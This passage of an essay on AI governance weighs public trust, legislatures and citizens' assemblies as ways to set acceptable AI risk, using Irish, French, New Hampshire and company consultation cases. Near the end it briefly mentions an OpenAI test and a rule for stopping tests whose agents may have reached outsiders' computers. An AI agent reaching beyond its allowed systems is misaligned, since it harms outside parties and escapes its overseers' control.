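Fewer polls ask whom people would put in charge. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails. Democrats and independents trusted the government significantly less than other respondents did, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. If Rose is right, some of the distrust will shift to Republicans when Democrats take power, and a body more independent of the ruling party might keep more people's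 trust.

The preference for independent experts counts against both Altman and Mike Johnson, but it isn't an endorsement of any particular experts. A respondent may picture a neutral scientist, but the actual experts disagree with one another and often depend on AI companies for access. Respondents may also trust experts to design guardrails without wanting them to decide how much harm those guardrails should allow.

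### Legislatures

An elected legislature is the ordinary place to decide how much risk is acceptable. It can debate the trade-off in public and write a limit into law, and voters can remove members who got it wrong. It can also delegate the details, as Congress did with nuclear power. Lobbying and delay are more serious problems than members' lack of expertise, because members would be setting the acceptable level of harm and could let specialists estimate how likely that harm is.

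A legislature also represents only its own voters. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. If Congress accepted a 1% chance of a global disaster, it would be accepting that risk for everyone else too. This objection to legitimacy applies to governments as much as to executives, and is one reason some democratic theorists want a body with a wider membership.

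### The proposal for a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, usually to resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Its members hear from experts, discuss the issue and vote on recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the Taiwanese ambassador and former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly to set the pace of AI development. It would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

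Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each rival should then slow down if it is more than 75% confident that the other will too, since 75% of 4 is 3. On this account, nobody has to force the rivals to slow down, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

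Reassuring a rival government requires verification and a witness all sides trust. Landemore and Tang think evaluators hired by AI companies, working to the companies' own risk thresholds, can't provide that reassurance. An independent assembly could set a threshold that neither the US nor the Chinese government wrote, but it would still need technical inspectors to check whether anyone was exceeding it.

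The comparison also assumes that a shared slowdown is the best outcome for everyone. If racing against a rival that has slowed down were worth 5, racing would be the better choice at any level of trust. Officials who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others value racing this way, and an assembly would change their choice only if it changed that belief.

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a faster plan in three stages. First, companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. Second, people would debate the draft with each other online. Third, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could replace the draft. The resulting statement would have moral weight, like the Universal Declaration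 of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their views have biases. The companies whose power is in dispute also have a conflict of interest, because they own the systems that would write the first draft. Public authorities or rival teams could run the same answers through other models to see whether the summary changes.

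### What past assemblies achieved

Citizens' assemblies have handled hard moral questions before. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. Deciding whether to allow abortion is like deciding how much risk is acceptable, in that experts can inform the decision but can't make it. The 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate had a more technical task, which was to work out how to cut emissions fairly. Over about nine months they made 149 proposals, many of which the government and parliament then weakened or dropped.

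In a newer case, 56 New Hampshire residents spent three days on affordable housing in 2026 and produced six proposals, each with at least 70% support (Wilkinson, *When a Lottery Beat the Legislature*). A panel of legislators will decide which of them become bills in January 2027. The agreement is impressive after years of deadlock in the legislature, but the residents did not have to find money for their proposals or run for election.

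AI companies have run smaller public consultations. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model, then trained a model on them. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. In 2022 Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions of harassment in virtual reality, and it later held two forums on generative AI. These projects show that large consultations are feasible, but they gave the public no lasting power. In January 2026 a small team at Anthropic wrote the company's new constitution for its models with advice from outside experts but no comparable public process.

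Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a way to give a citizens' council some leverage over AI companies without a general power to regulate them. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

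### Speed, secrecy and technical depth

Nobody could have convened a citizens' assembly on 27 June 2026 to decide whether OpenAI should continue its test. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this and separates four tasks. It says assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable risk, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose incidents. In emergencies, officials would act within limits an assembly had set in advance. For example, the assembly could require a company to stop a test if it can't rule out that its agents have reached outsiders' computers.

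The same division reduces the problem of secrecy. To decide how much risk to accept, members would need an honest account of how likely the harm is, how large it could be and who would suffer it, but not the details of a software weakness or a dangerous virus. Some of this information may still be classified or commercially sensitive, and officials who decide what to withhold could influence the members' decision.

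A harder objection to answer is that the subject is technical. Most of the 56 New Hampshire residents already knew something about the cost of a home, but few people have a sense of what a 5% chance of losing control of an AI system means. Frazier would give his council three months of briefing, with materials compiled by experts in government and industry. That is much longer than most assemblies get, but whoever chose the experts could steer the council, just as they could steer an expert panel. To limit this, organisers could let opposing experts brief the members and question each other in front of them.

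Chance also affects how an assembly votes. If the country were evenly split on a proposal, a random group of 100 people would quite often divide 55 to 45, and about one group in 18 would divide 60 to 40 or more unevenly. A narrow vote on an acceptable level of risk would therefore be weak evidence of what the public would want after the same discussion. Organisers could require a large majority, or run several separate assemblies and see whether they reach the same answer.
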